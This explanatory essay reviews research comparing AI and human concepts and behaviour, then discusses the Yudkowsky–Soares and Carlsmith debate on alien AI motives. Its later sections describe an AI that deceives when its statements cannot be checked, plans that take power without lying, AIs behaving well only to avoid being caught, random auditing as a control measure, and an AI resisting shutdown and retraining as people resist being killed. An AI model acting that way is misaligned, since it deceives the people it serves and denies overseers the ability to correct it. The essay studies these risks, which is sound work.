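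Coarse agreement may be enough to predict that an AI will treat a wolf more like a dog than like a truck, but it is a weaker reason to expect that the AI will separate persuasion from manipulation where a person would. All these comparisons are between AIs. Language models learn from human writing, so their agreement could come from that shared source rather than from the structure of the world.

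### Do models arrange behaviors alike?

*On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) uses three of the same measures to compare behaviors instead of inputs. The researchers trained 75 "shifts" for each of 14 language models. A shift is a fixed list of numbers for each layer, which they add to the model's activity whatever the input. Each shift makes the model behave in one way, such as answering in French or adopting a persona. They then compared how the 75 shifts were arranged in each model, for example whether the shift for French was closer to the one for Spanish than to the one for bullet points.

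Models from different families had an average RSA score of 0.64, far above the level for shuffled behaviors. The researchers measured a pair's capability by how well its weaker member predicted text. Across the 91 pairs, more capable pairs were more similar by RSA (rank correlation 0.68) and mutual nearest neighbors (0.40), but less similar by CKA (-0.38). The disagreement may be partly because CKA took the lengths of the shifts into account and RSA didn't. The CKA result is weak evidence of a real decline, because the researchers' test implies that chance alone would produce a correlation this low about 7 percent of the time.

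The study shows which behaviors researchers can induce in different models and that these behaviors are organized similarly, but it doesn't show how the models will act without intervention. An honest persona and a deceptive one could have the same relation to all the other personas in two models, even if only one of the models is honest by default.

### Sorting objects as people do

In *Human Alignment of Neural Network Representations*, Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues (2022) compared image networks with people, mainly using data from a task in which people saw pictures of three objects and picked the odd one out. Other researchers had collected 1.46 million of these choices, covering 1,854 kinds of object. A network's odd one out is the picture left after pairing the two with the most similar representations. Guessing would match a person's choice a third of the time. No model could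 match more than about 67 percent of the choices, because people disagree about some groups, such as a knife, a table and a candelabra.

Networks that classified ImageNet photographs more accurately were hardly more human-like on this task. The correlation was 0.099, so accuracy accounted for only about 1 percent of the variation. Architecture and size also made almost no difference. The training data and objective mattered much more. Networks trained on images with text, or on larger and more varied collections, matched people better than networks trained on ImageNet alone.

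The networks contained more human-like structure than their raw similarities suggested. Muttenthaler and colleagues fitted a linear map to some of the human choices, which substantially improved the match on new objects. The map also helped on two other data sets, in which people had arranged pictures on a screen by similarity. Concepts related to food and animals were easy to recover, while those related to sports or royalty were harder. Like a newly fitted readout, such a map shows what information is available to a network, but not whether the network uses it.

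Networks' mistakes give more direct evidence about behavior. Studies from 2018 to 2021, which Muttenthaler and colleagues review, found that networks trained on ImageNet make very different mistakes from people, and that training on larger data sets makes their mistakes somewhat more consistent with people's. ImageNet networks also rely more on texture and less on shape than people do. A person who sees a cat's outline filled with elephant skin will probably call it a cat, while such a network may classify it as an elephant. The difference hardly shows in ordinary photographs, where shape and texture nearly always indicate the same object.

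Models with human-like representations seem to be more robust. Ilia Sucholutsky and Thomas Griffiths found in 2023 that, among 491 image models, those most similar to people performed better under distribution shifts. When models learned from only a few examples, though, the most and least human-like both did better than those in between, so similarity to people was helpful but not necessary. In 2025, some of the team that ran the odd-one-out comparison reported that fine-tuning image models on simulated human judgments also made them more robust. This is better evidence that human-like structure causes robustness, because the researchers changed the structure themselves. But robustness here means average accuracy, not agreement with people on particular answers.

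### A model trained on human choices

An AI can also learn to match human behavior directly. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024; published in *Nature* in 2025) built Centaur by fine-tuning a Llama model with 70 billion weights on more than 10 million choices made by over 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments. Centaur predicted the choices of new participants better than existing models designed by psychologists.

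Centaur also predicted people's choices well in experiments that differed from its training data. One gave a familiar task a new cover story, with magic carpets in place of spaceships. Another expanded a gambling task from two options to three, and a third involved logical reasoning, which the training data didn't cover. These results are some of the best evidence that a behavioral match can extend beyond the conditions in which it arose, though all the tests were psychology experiments described in words.

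Critics mostly object to calling Centaur a model of the mind. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) examines the spaceship task, known as the two-step task. A participant chooses between two options, each of which usually leads to a particular second choice, where there may be a reward. Some people plan using what they know about where each option leads, while others mostly repeat whatever was rewarded last time. Centaur reproduces this mixture, and its average prediction error is 0.51, compared with 0.59 for a model built for the task. This means Centaur typically gives a person's actual choice a probability of about 60 percent, and the specialized model about 56 percent. But Centaur has no explicit mechanism for planning, so its success doesn't show that it reaches its predictions the way people reach their decisions.

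*Not Even Wrong* (2025) adds that Centaur could probably model any data with enough regularity, including data that don't come from humans. This matters for prediction when conditions change, because a model that has learned regularities in people's choices may go wrong when people have a reason to break them. Wei Liu and Nai Ding tested this in 2025 by replacing the task instructions with an order to always answer "J". A person would presumably have obeyed, but Centaur often continued to predict what the original participants had chosen. It seems to rely partly on patterns in earlier choices instead of on the task instructions.

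Centaur's success is also limited evidence about other AIs. It shows that researchers can train a language model to act like people in experiments. An AI trained to be a helpful assistant or a good programmer may be able to predict people's choices just as well but make different choices itself.

### What people expect of a language model

People already use human-like concepts to predict AIs. Someone who sees a chatbot solve a physics problem will probably trust it with simple arithmetic, because a person who can solve physics problems can nearly always do arithmetic. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) measured such inferences in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* Participants estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, then saw how it had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972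 of these judgments on questions from 79 tasks, including law, mathematics and logic puzzles.

For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't revise their estimates. A fine-tuned BERT model could learn to predict when they did. Given one pair in which people had revised their estimates and one in which they hadn't, it correctly identified which was which 81 percent of the time. It also predicted that people would revise more often after a wrong answer than after a right one.

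The language models didn't always follow the same pattern. The 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 correctly tracked which position a soccer player named Claire ended up in after several swaps, then failed on a nearly identical question about her teammate Alice. It also correctly answered a question about what Hume thought morality was based on, but failed to identify which of two short stories described something clearly wrong. In both cases, people who had seen the correct answer became more confident that the model would correctly answer the question it got wrong.

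To score such expectations, Vafa and colleagues let $b$ be the probability that people give to a correct answer, and let $y$ be 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. The score for one question is

$$yb + \alpha(1-y)(1-b)$$

where $\alpha$ is how much more it matters to foresee a wrong answer than a right one. They then rescale the average so that it lies between 0 and 1. A cautious user has a high $\alpha$ and relies on the model only when $b$ is at least $\alpha/(1+\alpha)$. An $\alpha$ of 1 gives a threshold of 50 percent, and an $\alpha$ of 99 gives one of 99 percent. The table shows the scores of four of the eight models tested.

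| Model | Score at a 50% threshold | Score at a 99% threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (7 billion weights) | 0.466 | 0.392 |
| Llama 2 (70 billion weights) | 0.512 | 0.381 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.528 | 0.382 |
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.379 |

Of the models tested, GPT-4 matched people's expectations best when right and wrong answers counted equally, and worst when wrong answers counted most. Vafa and colleagues conclude that large models can give people false confidence, but the reversal is very small. At the 99 percent threshold, the score depends almost entirely on wrong answers. GPT-4's score there implies that, for the questions it gets wrong, people would put its chance of answering correctly at a little over 60 percent on average, and the figure for Alpaca is only slightly lower. Each score rests on 500 sampled pairs and on BERT's estimates of what people would believe, so a gap of this size may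 be noise. A safer conclusion is that GPT-4's greater ability didn't make its mistakes easier to foresee.

A more capable model can make more mistakes in use. Suppose one model can do only arithmetic. Users notice this and ask it only arithmetic questions, so it answers them all correctly. Another model can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus, which is true of hardly any person. Users who see it solve the hardest problems will trust it with all three, and if they ask the same number of questions of each kind, it will get a third of them wrong. Current models are far more capable than the ones in this study, and people have had time to learn how they behave, so the particular failures it found may have disappeared. But unusual combinations of skills would still mislead anyone who expects a model's skills to go together as a person's do.

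### Would an AI's drives be alien?

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that the motives of AIs will be strange in a much more dangerous way. Carlsmith summarizes their main argument roughly as follows:

1. Current methods produce AIs with a complex tangle of alien drives that happened to lead to rewarded behavior in training.
2. The world that such an AI would most want is nearly worthless by human standards.
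3. A superintelligent AI could take over and create that world.
4. Building superintelligence with anything like current methods would therefore be a catastrophe.

Yudkowsky and Soares often compare training to natural selection. Evolution favored people who had many descendants, and for a long time human drives served that end. Then people invented condoms, which separated sex from having children. An observer who had seen only our ancestors could easily have concluded that they wanted as many descendants as possible. Yudkowsky and Soares add that superintelligent AIs would constantly face situations unlike those in their training, because they would have so many more options.

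Carlsmith, who wrote the reply shortly before joining Anthropic, thinks the drives may well be alien but isn't sure. Natural selection couldn't make people care about genetic fitness as such, because they had no concept of it until recently. But language models learn what people mean by honesty, helpfulness and harm before anyone trains them to be assistants. He also complains that pessimists count an AI's strange behavior in new situations as evidence that alignment is hard, but don't count good behavior there as evidence that it is easy.

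The research on representations doesn't strongly support either side, and none of the comparisons measured motives. Models share broad categories with one another and, to some extent, with people, which makes it less likely that their concepts are entirely alien. But the finer structure differs, and that might matter for a concept such as consent, where small details decide many cases.

### From knowing a concept to acting on it

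An AI can fully understand a human value without caring about it, just as a con artist has to understand honesty well to imitate it. Carlsmith accepts this but argues that if an AI learns a concept early, training is more likely to build its motives from that concept. If a model already represents "following the user's instructions", a small change might be enough to make it act on that representation, and training may produce that change more easily than a new and stranger drive.

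The experiments on emergent misalignment offer some support for using human-like concepts to predict how an AI will act. Telling a model during training that it was evil largely kept training on insecure code from making it malicious in general. This effect is hard to explain unless human concepts of character help determine what the model learns. But the concept that shaped the model's behavior in these experiments was malice. A model trained on human writing learns concepts of both saints and con artists, so its human-like concepts don't show which of them it will resemble.

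Centaur also illustrates the gap between predicting choices and being motivated to make them. It can predict the choices of both cautious and reckless people, including those they regret. If predicting a choice were enough to have the motive behind it, Centaur would have to share all these people's aims at once.

### How close do the motives have to be?

Carlsmith's main reply doesn't depend on AIs having human-like motives. He concedes that if an AI reshaped the world to pursue its own long-term goals, even slightly wrong goals could be disastrous. He thinks developers should instead aim for AIs that follow instructions and refuse to seize power. Such an AI can want a different future from the one we want, as long as it rejects certain actions in the situations it will actually meet and any odd behavior in them isn't catastrophic.

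He imagines an AI that cares about "schmonesty", a concept that matches honesty throughout training but differs from it in some other cases. The difference needn't be dangerous. Two honest people may also disagree about unusual cases, such as whether a misleading silence is a lie, and we can often trust both.

How dangerous schmonesty is depends on where it differs from honesty. One version might count writing fiction as lying, so the AI would refuse to write novels, which would be annoying but safe. Another might forbid only false statements that someone could later check. Training would reward this version as much as honesty, because trainers can punish only the lies they detect, but the AI would deceive people when they couldn't check its statements, which is when they most need the truth. Either version could agree with honesty on 99.9 percent of statements, so the overall degree of similarity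 doesn't show which one is safe.

Carlsmith compares the task to classifying images. Classifiers make mistakes on specially altered pictures that wouldn't fool a person, yet they are often reliable enough on new photographs. Muttenthaler and colleagues found that networks could become much better at recognizing objects without sorting them more like people, which fits this view. Under distribution shift, though, the 50 ImageNet classifiers in D'Amour and colleagues' study got only about 26 percent of the ObjectNet photographs right. Newer classifiers do better, but even one that was right 99.9 percent of the time would make a thousand mistakes in a million pictures. Carlsmith agrees that an AI capable of destroying the world would have to meet a far higher standard.

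A second difficulty is that a capable AI searches for options that serve its purpose, as well as judging the ones it meets. Suppose its test for dishonesty wrongly passes one harmful plan in a thousand. The AI will almost certainly reject any single harmful plan, but if it searches through 10,000 of them, about ten will pass. Carlsmith calls this problem the "nearest unblocked neighbor". He points out that it would affect even an AI with perfectly human standards of honesty, since a clever enough planner might find a way to take power without lying. He hopes that restricting what AIs can do will leave them few such plans to find.

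Carlsmith also doubts that the step from safe to dangerous situations has to be large. Developers could make an AI more capable only while it has no opportunity to do serious harm, then test it thoroughly before giving it new powers. They could also keep checking a random sample of its real work, so that the AI couldn't tell a dangerous case from one that someone will examine. These measures would make the familiar inputs more like the new ones, which helps with every kind of prediction from similarity. They would help less if the AI was behaving well only to avoid being caught, which he treats as a separate and serious problem.

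He grants that alien motives are harder for people to predict, and he calls relying on them in superintelligent AIs extremely dangerous. But he disagrees with Yudkowsky and Soares that strange motives make a disaster nearly certain. He seems right about this, because their argument needs a further reason to think that the strangeness will lead to a grab for power and not just a harmless quirk. Evidence from today's image and language models can't settle how likely a grab for power is, since few experiments have given a model a real opportunity for one.

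### The anthropomorphic AI dilemma

Another argument, known as the anthropomorphic AI dilemma, is that AIs will be hard to handle whether or not they resemble us. If an AI as capable as a person works internally much as people do, its developers could probably improve it quickly. They could enlarge it, share its best ideas among thousands of copies, and let it learn directly from results that no human would live to see. Its abilities might then grow faster than people could adapt. If it doesn't work as people do, it will be hard to understand and so hard to direct.

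The second half assumes that people understand each other partly by consulting their own minds. You can guess what someone will do with a coffee cup because it means much the same to both of you. If a mind worked on different principles, you could only predict it from patterns in its past behavior, which may not hold when its circumstances change. Llama 2's failure on the question about Alice is a small example, since people expected it to succeed because their own way of solving such puzzles works equally well for any player.

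Few AIs will have concepts that are wholly human-like or wholly alien. The comparisons of vision and language models suggest a mixture of familiar categories and unfamiliar details. Researchers can also predict an unfamiliar system without empathy. Huang and colleagues used swaps to predict when a language model would be right about prices in a new currency, though the task was simple.

An AI that was easy to predict because it resembled us might not be safe. Carlsmith notes that people generally resist being killed or having their values changed by force. If an AI had human motives and saw shutdown as being killed and retraining as having its values changed by force, we would expect it to resist both.
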